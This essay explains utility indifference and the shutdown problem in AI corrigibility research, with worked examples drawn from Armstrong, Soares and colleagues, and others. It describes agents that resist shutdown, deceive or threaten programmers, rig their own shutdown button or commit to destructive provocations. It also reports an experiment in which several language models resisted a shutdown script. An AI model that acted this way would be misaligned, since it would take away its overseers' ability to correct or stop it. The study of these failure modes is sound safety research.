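# The flaws found in utility indifference as a way to make an AI agent accept shutdown

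## What is a corrigible agent, and what is the shutdown problem?

Utility indifference is a proposed method for building an AI agent that will let people switch it off. The agent has a shutdown button, and its designers adjust how it scores outcomes so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. An agent with nothing to gain or lose from a press should, on the face of it, leave the button alone. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the method, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) later examined a version of it. Armstrong co-wrote that paper with three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they found that utility indifference did not produce one.

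The shutdown problem is a test case that covers a small part of corrigibility. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. Why this is hard depends on the kind of agent.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

A utility function represents an agent's goal by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 Stanford talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a robot that has to fill a cauldron and whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Actions rarely guarantee their outcomes, so the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An expected utility maximiser takes the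 action with the highest expected utility.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an introduction to the 2015 paper, explains expected value with a casino example. A gambler who values every dollar equally wins $100 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, so the gamble is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 10 = $55. The casino then offers to raise the chance of the big prize from one half to three quarters but cut that prize to $90. The gambler should accept, because the new gamble is worth 3/4 × 90 + 1/4 × 10 = $70. An agent that maximises expected value will accept a slightly smaller prize for a large enough increase in the chance of winning it, and the shutdown problem comes from the same kind of trade.

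The usual argument for expecting an advanced AI to behave like this gambler is that anything else wastes resources. Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an early account of the incentives of goal-driven machines, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles without ever improving its position by its own preferences. A theorem dating back to John von Neumann's work in economics shows that an agent free of such exploitable patterns behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Omohundro infers that a system able to inspect and improve itself will remove its own irrationalities and come close to that ideal.

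That claim is about a limiting case, and Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that philosophers dispute how well it describes artificial agents. The results about utility indifference concern the idealised maximiser.

### Why a maximiser avoids shutdown

Engineers like to reassure nervous onlookers by saying, "We can always unplug it!" Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers that answer from the position of a chess robot. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, and it can't win games while unplugged.

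Suppose, for illustration, that the robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running and none if the roboticist unplugs it, and that it puts the chance of being unplugged at one half. If it plays on as usual, it expects to win 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 0 = 50 games. If it first takes the time to lock away the socket, it can win 10 fewer games, but the chance of being unplugged falls to one in ten, so it expects to win 9/10 × 90 = 81. The robot therefore locks away the socket, and it would do so even if the job meant 44 fewer wins. Omohundro adds that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, since a chess utility function doesn't penalize murder.

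This requires no survival instinct. Yudkowsky's cauldron robot builds several other agents to carry on if something happens to it, but only because they make a full cauldron slightly more probable. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its operators altered it to prefer bottle caps, the future would contain fewer stamps, so the alteration is bad by its present preferences. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent is clever enough to see that its programmers meant it to have another goal. That knowledge gives it a motive to deceive them.

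Soares and colleagues say that the incentive to resist shutdown holds for almost any utility function. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, allows an exception for "perverse" goals such as turning yourself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. Thorstad's objection is more fundamental. An agent may have many goals at once, and staying on could serve one of them without serving the whole set. One of those goals might be respect for human preferences, and it might outweigh the rest. Without assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, we can't conclude that it will resist shutdown just because staying on serves almost any goal.

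I think Thorstad is right about the inference, but his point is a weaker objection to the shutdown problem than to the wider case for catastrophic risk, which is its main target. People want an off-switch in case they have got the agent's goals wrong. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives this as the reason for studying shutdown separately: an agent that always did what we want would also shut down when we wanted, but nobody yet knows how to make one reliably.

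Tests on real systems have had mixed results. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. None of these models has an explicit utility function, so the experiment bears only loosely on the argument about maximisers.

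### Why a hard-coded switch fails

Many machines have off-switches that work. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information that it can be shut down and no way to prevent it. Soares and colleagues agree that it is easy to make simple agents stop when someone presses a button. A natural idea is to do the same with a powerful agent by writing a few lines of code that halt everything when the button is pressed.

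Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes what happens when a shutdown routine is added to a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. The program still searches for ways to make paperclips. If it models the world well, it predicts that the routine will at some point reduce the number of paperclips it makes. If it can also edit its own code, deleting the routine and hiding the deletion from the programmers both score highly as plans. Arbital calls such code reflectively inconsistent, meaning that the code would change itself if it could.

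Locking an agent out of its own code does not help much if the agent is capable enough. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that a system that gains by modifying itself will look for a way around any barrier, perhaps by building proxy agents to run the computations it cannot run itself, or by adding a new layer of software on top of the one it cannot change.

Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties to the utility function for deceiving programmers or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain from changing the programmers' beliefs, so it would look for ways to do so that fall outside the written definition of "deception". Even if it found none, they argue, building a system that searches for them would be a mistake. In their comparison, adding penalties makes as little sense as fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating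 coil.

Researchers instead want an agent whose goals already favour having a shutdown switch. Arbital's test is whether the agent would write its own shutdown routine if it found that its code lacked one.

### The 2015 definition of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

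The repair clause is less settled than the rest. Arbital includes it only in a stronger, optional form of corrigibility, on the grounds that people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its off-switch to one that helps with its own shutdown.

### A model in three steps

To study shutdown mathematically, Soares and colleagues strip the situation down to three moments.

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set of options.
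2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o. Some of the possible observations show that the button has gone down; the set of these is called Press.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

The agent assigns a probability p(o; a1) to each observation o after each first action a1. The model allows for manipulation because the agent's first action can change how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed. The agent might cut a wire, reassure the programmers, or frighten them.

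The agent maximises a utility function U(a1, o, a2), which can depend on everything that happened, and it plans backwards. For each first action and each observation it works out its best reply:

best(a1, o) = the a2 that maximises U(a1, o, a2)

It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that it will reply in that way:

first action = the a1 that maximises the sum, over all o, of p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, best(a1, o))

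These formulas do not force the agent to stop. The button is a signal, and shutting down is one of the second actions the agent may choose. Suppose the chess robot is the agent and its utility is the number of wins. After a press, it can halt and play no further games or continue and play 100, so it continues. It has no need to guard the button, since a press does not reduce the wins it expects. The agent has a motive to tamper only when a press would change what it does, so any design that makes it obey has to deal with that motive.

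The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want the agent to do. It may contain mistakes, which is why they need a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues simply assume that the programmers possess a U_S, and they concede that this is unrealistic, because saying what counts as a safe shutdown is a difficult problem of its own. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U that meets at least five conditions, which they call desiderata:

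1. If the button goes down, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents (programs or machines that work for it) and successors (new versions of itself) only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

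The third condition matters even though an agent that switches itself off seems harmless. An agent that finds shutdown very rewarding but cannot reach the button could do something alarming enough to make the programmers press it.

The fifth condition rules out a trivial answer, since an agent that does nothing would have no motive to touch the button. Thornley adds a practical reason to require usefulness, which is that developers may build useful agents that resist shutdown if the only shutdownable ones are useless.

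Later authors have kept most of this list, though not always all of it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates all five conditions. Thornley's version of the problem has no counterpart to the fourth and requires only that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the third because an agent whose actions were about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. Soares and colleagues leave some room for this by saying that not every action that changes the probability of a press is manipulative, but they offer no formal test for which ones are.

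The list is also narrower than their definition of corrigibility. It doesn't require the agent to repair a broken shutdown button, and it prohibits deceiving the programmers only about button presses.

### What the button is for

Soares and colleagues say they do not expect to use these techniques to fit real agents with literal shutdown buttons. They chose to study shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that raises the difficulties of corrigibility on a small scale and is simple enough to formalise. They also thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like a method for combining two utility functions.

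MIRI's researchers have since had some regrets about how they framed the shutdown problem. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints material MIRI put online in 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they would rather have called it something like the "preference-learning problem". The button stands for a single yes-or-no fact that an agent gets from people and uses to decide what to pursue. They wanted to know whether an agent could accept even that much without removing the mechanism or manipulating the people. They recall that a surprising number of readers saw the simple mathematics and concluded that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical. Their reasoning was that if a natural design for correctable agents existed, some trace of it should show up in a toy model, and that real-world complications would not make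 the problem easier.

Thornley takes the shutdown button more literally. An agent would be shutdownable if the button always worked, people could always reach it, and the agent always responded to it. Shutdownability would be worth having even if other problems remained unsolved.

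## How does a compensating payment make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button?

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score the agent by U_N if the button isn't pressed and by U_S if it is. Soares and colleagues begin with this mixture in a simplified setting where the agent observes only whether the button was pressed. U_S assigns a fixed utility c to any second action that counts as shutting down and a lower utility to any that doesn't, so the agent shuts down if the button is pressed. Whether it leaves the button alone depends on the size of c.

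### A fixed payoff for shutting down

A utility function has no natural scale. Adding 100 to every number in U_S, or doubling them all, would not change any choice made by an agent that maximises U_S alone. The scale matters in a mixture of U_S and U_N because the agent compares numbers from one with numbers from the other.

Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The default action is worth 10 by U_N if the button stays up, and it leaves the chance of a press at 0.5. Deceiving the programmers costs the agent some effort, so it is worth only 9 if the button stays up, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Provoking the programmers is also worth 9 if the button stays up, and it raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

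- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- deceive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoke: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Deceiving beats the default when c is below 7.75, and provoking beats it when c is above 10.25.

| Payoff c for shutting down | Default | Deceive | Provoke | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevent the press |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | leave the button alone |
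| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | cause the press |

Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist. Their Theorem 1 concerns any action that lowers the chance of a press at some cost in U_N, and states that the agent will take it in preference to the default if c is low enough. The threshold is

v − (p × k) / d

where v is what the manipulative action is worth if the button stays up, k is how much less that is than the default's worth, p is the chance of no press under the default, and d is how much the manipulation adds to that chance. In the example this gives 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 is the mirror image for actions that make a press more likely, with a plus sign in place of the minus.

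The safe range between the thresholds exists only because manipulation itself takes some utility away from the agent. If deceiving or provoking the programmers took away 0.1 instead of 1, c would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. If it took away nothing, c would have to be exactly 10. A capable agent probably loses little utility by manipulating people, so the designers of the most worrying agents have the least room for error.

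Thorstad restates a theorem of Thornley's that reaches a similar conclusion without assigning numbers to outcomes. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed over what it expects if it is pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has no objection to tampering itself and cares only about the consequences. Thorstad's point about respect for human preferences also applies here, at least after people have asked the agent to stop.

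In the example, the designers could set c to 10, the most the agent can get under U_N if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues recommend this choice for their simplified setting, where it removes the incentive either to prevent or to cause a press. For a real agent, the designers would have to know in advance how well it was going to do, and the right value of c would change with its prospects. Suppose c is 10 and the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of its default action to 100, while manipulating the programmers still lowers the payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, and deceiving the programmers to prevent a press is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10 = 90.1. If bad luck instead cuts the default's value to 2, provoking a press is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, against 6 for the default.

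### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong (2010) had already described a payoff that does this in the technical report *Utility indifference*, which Arbital credits as the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. The report begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it turns on people. A clever AI would respond by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted an AI to which being blown up was no worse than rebelling successfully. If such an AI rebelled, it would probably ignore the explosives, because a plan that leaves them out is simpler and less likely to fail, and people could then destroy it.

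Directly giving destruction the same utility as rebellion would require finding the utility of rebellion in the AI's utility function, and anyone able to do that would set it to zero or minus infinity instead. Armstrong therefore tied the adjustment to a random event X inside the detonator, which is easier to specify. X is almost certain to be 1, in which case the explosives go off, but very rarely it is 0 and they fail.

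Consider all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment of X. Call the worlds in which X comes out as 1 E1, and the worlds in which it comes out as 0 E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two groups, weighted by probability. Armstrong leaves the utility u of every E0 world alone and gives each E1 world a new utility:

v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0)

Suppose E1 contains two equally likely worlds worth 0 and 4, and the E0 worlds average 50. The E1 worlds average 2, so each gains 48, which makes them worth 48 and 52. The gap between them is still 4, but they now average 50, so the AI no longer loses anything on average from the detonation. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on how likely X is to equal 1.

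In the discussion below Armstrong's online post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader remarked that the AI would act as if it were certain that X would be 0, and asked whether designers could get the same result by editing its beliefs. Armstrong agreed about the behaviour but preferred to edit the utilities. An AI with edited beliefs would still prefer the worlds in which the explosives fail, so it might try to change those beliefs, and after the event it would know that something it had thought impossible had happened.

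Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin toss. A gambler who is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will a gambler who knows it might land heads but receives the same fixed reward whenever it does, because the bet doesn't change what they get on heads.

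The proposal depends on the AI being unable to influence X. Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement for X, partly so that its probability would stay constant. He also wanted to keep the AI from working out that X could not come out as 0, because the average U(E0) would then be zero divided by zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke later formalized the requirement by defining an event as "unriggable" if its probability, at every point in the agent's history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

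Another reader of the online post proposed a way to break the scheme, in which the AI holds a lottery ticket and commits to dying if the ticket loses. Armstrong answered that the AI could only set off the detonator. By then the ticket has lost in both the E0 and E1 worlds, so the compensation equals the value of a losing ticket. The reader accepted this answer.

More basically, several readers objected that the method needs access to the AI's utility function, and anyone with that access could check the function directly. Armstrong replied that the adjustment requires only having the function, not knowing which outcomes it will lead to. That is a fair defence for an agent with an explicit utility function, but it doesn't help with an agent that lacks one. Armstrong also cautioned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the adjustment and still undo its purpose, for instance by placing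 a higher value on rebellion in worlds where X never happens.

### From a random event to a button

Armstrong's AI does not have to cooperate, because the explosives do the work. An agent with a shutdown button has to choose to stop, and the press is a human decision, which the agent can influence. Soares and colleagues carried the compensation over to this case with the following utility function:

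- if the button stays up, U = U_N(a1, o, a2)
- if the button goes down, U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1)

The compensation term f is

f(a1) = E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

Given that the agent has taken the first action a1, E[U_N | not Press; a1] is the average of U_N over the outcomes in which the button is not pressed, and E[U_S | Press; a1] is the average of U_S over those in which it is pressed.

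*Proper value learning through indifference*, an informal account by Armstrong, explains the two parts of the payment with a donation. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation, and a fundraiser wants the money to go to Oxfam, where the donor thinks a pound does a tenth as much good. If the fundraiser offered to give the malaria charity £10 in return, the donor would prefer to switch, because the gift to Oxfam is worth something too. The donor is indifferent at £9, which is £10 for what the switch gives up minus £1 for what it still achieves.

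The first part of f, which corresponds to the £10, is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without a press. It removes the motive to prevent a press. The second part, which corresponds to the £1, is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down. It removes the motive to cause a press.

The earlier example shows why f needs both the bonus and the penalty. Suppose that after a press U_S gives 3 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. With the bonus alone, a press is worth 10 + 3 = 13 after the default action and 9 + 3 = 12 after provoking the programmers. The default then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.5 and provoking has 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7, so the agent causes a press. With the penalty alone, a press is worth 3 − 3 = 0. The default then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deceiving has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent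 prevents a press. With both parts, f is 10 − 3 = 7 for the default and 9 − 3 = 6 for either manipulation. Whether or not the button is pressed, the default is worth 10 and each manipulation is worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the agent had just won the lottery, f for the default would be 97 and the balance would still hold.

The penalty has to use the new utility function, not the old one. Armstrong's informal account first measures both parts by the agent's old values, then shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the new function is the old one minus 10 in every outcome. The agent would behave the same after the switch, so by its old values it has lost nothing and receives no compensation. But its score drops by 10, so it would resist the switch. Subtracting the expected value of the new function cancels any such constant, so the scale the designers chose for U_S no longer matters.

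The agent can work out how it will respond to a press from U_N and U_S, take the two averages, and then calculate f. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the agent's response depends on U and U contains f. By the time the agent responds, it has already taken its first action, and f depends only on that action. So f adds the same number to the score of every available second action and does not change which of them is best. In the example, shutting down after the default action scores 3 + 7 = 10 and carrying on scores 0 + 7 = 7, and the agent would choose to shut down whether f were 7 or 7,000.

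The calculation fails for an action that makes a button press certain or impossible, because one of the averages then covers no outcomes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) avoids this by assuming that no policy of the agent rules out either instruction. Agents that act over many steps also need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

### What the agent maximises before a press

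The agent's expected utility from a first action splits into two cases:

E[U; a1] = p(not Press; a1) × E[U | not Press; a1] + p(Press; a1) × E[U | Press; a1]

If the button stays up, U is just U_N, so the average in the first term is E[U_N | not Press; a1]. If the button goes down, U is U_S plus f, and its average is

E[U_S | Press; a1] + E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | not Press; a1] again. Both cases have the same value, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so

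**E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not Press; a1]**

Theorems 3 to 5 of Soares and colleagues describe how the resulting agent behaves. If it observes a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, which follows from the argument about circularity (Theorem 3). For its first action, it prefers whichever option has the higher expected U_N given no press (Theorem 4). This amounts to a kind of false belief, because the agent chooses its first action like a U_N-maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it carries on as a U_N-maximiser (Theorem 5).

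Theorem 3 satisfies the first desideratum, that the agent has reason to shut down after a button press, but the agent's earlier actions may have left it unable to. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference leads the agent to shut down whenever the human tells it to, but one of their assumptions is that nothing the agent does in pursuit of its normal goal will prevent it from obeying.

The second and third desiderata, against preventing and causing a press, also seem to follow. By Theorem 4, the agent will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press, so it won't deceive the programmers to do so if that lowers U_N by even 0.01. Under the fixed payoff, only one exact value of c would have ruled out even manipulation that sacrificed no U_N. But the agent doesn't protect the button either, and it prefers an action worth 10.01 in U_N to a default worth 10 even if the action halves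 the chance of a press.

Theorem 4 rules out only manipulation that requires the agent to give up some U_N. Soares and colleagues had warned that some innocent actions also fit this description, such as taking extra care over a subagent's off-switch when doing so happens to reassure the programmers. The description also leaves out some manipulative actions.

The agent satisfies the fifth desideratum, that it otherwise maximises U_N, on a particular reading. The literal reading is undesirable because an ordinary U_N-maximiser that knew about the button would try to stop people from pressing it. Under Theorem 5, the agent instead maximises U_N as if the button didn't exist, which causes other problems. In Armstrong's example, an agent can achieve a modest amount of its current goal now or a larger amount later, but it knows its goal will have changed by then. It chooses to wait and achieves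 neither. Similarly, an agent whose programmers switch it off every evening would keep starting jobs that produce results only at midnight.

The fourth desideratum, that the agent builds only subagents that obey shutdown, fails outright because U_S does not appear on the right-hand side of the identity. An action that ruins the agent's ability to shut down safely lowers the expected value of U_S after a press, but the penalty shrinks by the same amount. The agent therefore has no reason to use any resources to maintain its shutdown mechanism, as Theorem 6 states.

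The condition "not Press" appears in the identity, which undermines the second and third desiderata. The agent can raise the average of U_N over the outcomes without a press either by making those outcomes better or by changing which outcomes have a press in them. For example, it could build an arm that pushes the button whenever a coin lands the wrong way. The AI could not influence Armstrong's quantum event in this way, but it can influence a button that people press.

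## Why would an indifferent agent arrange for its own button to be pressed?

The agent scores each first action by its average U_N over the outcomes in which the button is not pressed, so it can raise the score by causing a press whenever U_N would otherwise be low. Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own design and illustrated it with a coin toss.

### The coin and the arm

In one example, the agent makes a single observation, which shows both whether the shutdown button was pressed and how a coin landed. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. For its first action, the agent can either watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

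If the agent just watches, the coin and the button are independent. Half of the outcomes without a press are heads, so watching scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button is pressed whenever the coin lands tails. All the outcomes without a press are then heads, so building the arm scores 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds it.

The arm does not affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time, so the average U_N over all outcomes is still 5. The other 5 comes from the compensation. Suppose, as before, that shutting down after a press is worth 3 under U_S. Once the arm is in place, the agent expects 10 if there is no press, so f is 10 − 3 = 7. When the coin lands tails, the arm pushes the button, the agent shuts down, and U is 3 + 7 = 10.

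| First action | Value of U if heads | Value of U if tails | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10 |

The agent's calculation is correct, because the utility function its designers gave it assigns the value of heads even when the coin lands tails.

Theorem 4 seemed to rule this out, but it measures U_N by its average over the outcomes without a press, and the arm raises that average. The agent would build the arm even if doing so lowered U_N by 4 in every outcome. Heads would then be worth 6 and tails −4, so the agent's score would be 6 with the arm and 5 if it only watched, although the average U_N over all outcomes would fall from 5 to 1. The arm doesn't have to be reliable either. If building it didn't lower U_N but it worked only 80% of the time, one tails in five would not lead to a press, and the score would be 5/0.6, or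 about 8.3.

A casino example in *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* looks similar but has a different fault. A gambler will win $100 if a hidden coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, and pressing a button replaces this prize with a fixed $50. If the attendant uncovers the coin and it shows tails, the gambler wants the button pressed, because the $50 is not updated once the coin is uncovered. By contrast, the agent with the arm makes its plan before anyone knows how the coin will land, and the plan raises the value of a press from 5 to 10.

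### Betting everything on a lottery

Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, later replaced the coin with a lottery. Suppose U_N counts dollars, the agent has $1,000, and a $1,000 ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1 million. The ticket is worth ten cents on average, so an ordinary money-maximiser would keep its cash. The indifferent agent buys the ticket and builds an arm that pushes the button unless the ticket wins. It then has $1 million in every outcome without a press, so the plan scores 1,000,000, while keeping the cash scores 1,000.

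The trick works for any uncertain event. Suppose outcome i has probability p_i and is worth u_i under U_N, and r_i is the chance of a press after it. The agent's score is

(sum of p_i × (1 − r_i) × u_i) / (sum of p_i × (1 − r_i))

If the agent controls the r_i, it gets the highest score by making a press certain after every outcome except the best one. Each sum then has only one term, the probability of the best outcome cancels, and the score equals the value of that outcome. This holds however unlikely the best outcome is, provided it is possible. Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best cases.

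In discussing a related design, Arbital calls a button that an agent treats this way an "outcome pump". That design gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 75% for U_N and 25% for U_S, whatever the real chance of a press. Its agent would act as if the same lottery ticket trick gave it a 75% chance of winning, while an agent using the 2015 formula acts as if it were certain to win.

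Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the arm in a toy model of a car factory. The agent normally builds ten petrol cars at each time step, until people press a button to signal that they want electric cars instead. At one step it can gamble for twenty cars. If it loses, it gets none and the arm presses the button. The gamble breaks even at a 50% chance of winning, if we count only that step's cars. An agent with no compensation gambled only when the chance was 70%, the highest value tested, because losing would also end its profitable petrol production. With compensation modelled on the 2015 formula, the agent gambled at every chance tested, down to 30%, where the gamble yields six cars on average instead of ten.

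Holtman ran this test mainly to check that the simulator reproduced a known failure, and the agent gave up nothing to build the arm. The result confirms the derivation, but it is weak evidence of how often a real agent would find such an opportunity.

### Preventing presses that follow good news

The same formula gives the agent a reason to stop some presses. Suppose somebody else has built an arm that pushes the button when the coin lands heads. The button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands tails, so the agent's score is 0. Removing the arm raises the score to 5, so the agent will remove it, which violates the second desideratum.

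The agent could also influence whether the button is pressed by changing the people who press it. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers might be inclined to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, which gives the agent an incentive to modify them so that they lose this inclination.

Suppose a project has an even chance of success, and U_N is 100 for success and 10 for failure. The programmers can see that what U_N rates as success would be a disaster, so they will press the button 90% of the time if the project succeeds and never if it fails. The probability of success with no press is 0.05, and the probability of failure with no press is 0.5. The agent's score is the average of U_N over these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is (0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 10)/0.55, or about 18. If the agent could talk the programmers out of ever pressing,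 its score would be 55. If it could also get them to press after every failure, its score would be 100.

This half of the flaw is more serious because it affects the cases the button is for. The programmers want a button in case U_N is wrong, and when it is wrong, an outcome that scores well under U_N can be what alarms them. The agent has the most to gain from manipulating people when they would press the button for that reason.

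### Causing damage after a setback

An agent that cannot reach its button, or build anything that can, has to get people to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that, so that they will, it may commit itself in advance to doing something destructive whenever it suffers a setback. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's researchers similarly warn that proposals that amount to making an AI believe nobody can ever press the button give it an incentive to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback".

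The agent has a reason to choose a provocation that badly frightens the programmers. Suppose a project succeeds half the time and is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent commits to responding to failure with a minor provocation that leads the programmers to press the button half the time, its score rises from 5 to 5/0.75, or about 6.7. If it instead commits to an attack that leads them to press it 95% of the time, its score rises to 5/0.525, or about 9.5.

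Making U_N penalise the damage would not help much. Suppose U_N gives −20 to a failure followed by an attack. The attack comes only after a failure, and 95% of the time it leads to a press, which removes that outcome from the average. That leaves a 2.5% chance of a failure with no press, so the agent's score is (5 − 0.5)/0.525, or about 8.6. A penalty in U_S would have no effect, because f cancels whatever the agent expects from U_S.

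The agent has to commit to the threat before the setback, either by setting up a machine or program that carries it out automatically or by altering itself so that it will carry it out. After the setback, every remaining outcome contains it, whether or not the button is pressed, so an agent that recalculated its score then would gain nothing by frightening anyone.

### Is an agent that shuts itself down harmless?

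An agent that switches itself off after bad luck may seem merely a nuisance, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the coin and the arm can look innocuous. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make the best case for a stronger claim, that wanting to be shut down could make an AI safer. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, they propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles between the AI and its button and remove them as it completed useful tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would use this skill to reach the button instead of harming anyone.

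Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI whose goal is to be shut down might behave in annoying or dangerous ways to make people shut it down. They reply that people can learn from this failure, adjust the AI's surroundings and start again. One adjustment is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, so that misbehaving is a less effective way to reach its goal than doing its job. Their reply assumes that people survive the misbehaviour, and they add in a footnote that they wouldn't want an AI with access to a bomb to destroy itself along with much of the population.

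Even if this defence works for an agent that always wants to be off, it does not apply to the indifferent agent, which arranges to be off when things are going badly by U_N's measure and on when they are going well. If U_N is faulty, the agent may be on or off at the wrong times. Goldstein and Robinson's AI would press its button as soon as it escaped human control, whereas an indifferent agent whose escape had gone well would have no reason to shut down.

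A slow shutdown would not discourage the indifferent agent either, because the compensation depends on whether the agent observes a press, and it makes up for any drop in what the agent expects from shutting down. Even a prompt shutdown does not undo the agent's gambles. The $1,000 is gone when the ticket loses, and an agent running a company could stake the whole company in the same way.

If people promised to press the button at the first sign of a threat, a mild threat would be enough, which would probably reduce the damage. But the agent could then bring about a press whenever it liked, which would make the gambling easier. The counterexamples show that utility indifference is not free from manipulation, though Goldstein and Robinson name this freedom as its main advantage over their own proposal.

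### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with evidential decision theory, one of two main theories of rational choice. They take the phrase "managing the news" from the philosopher David Lewis, who objected that the theory "commends an irrational policy" of seeking good news about things one can't control.

Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that under evidential decision theory you choose the act that would be the best news about the world, while under causal decision theory you choose the act you expect to improve the world most. Both theories use probabilities that depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the causal theory requires this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential.

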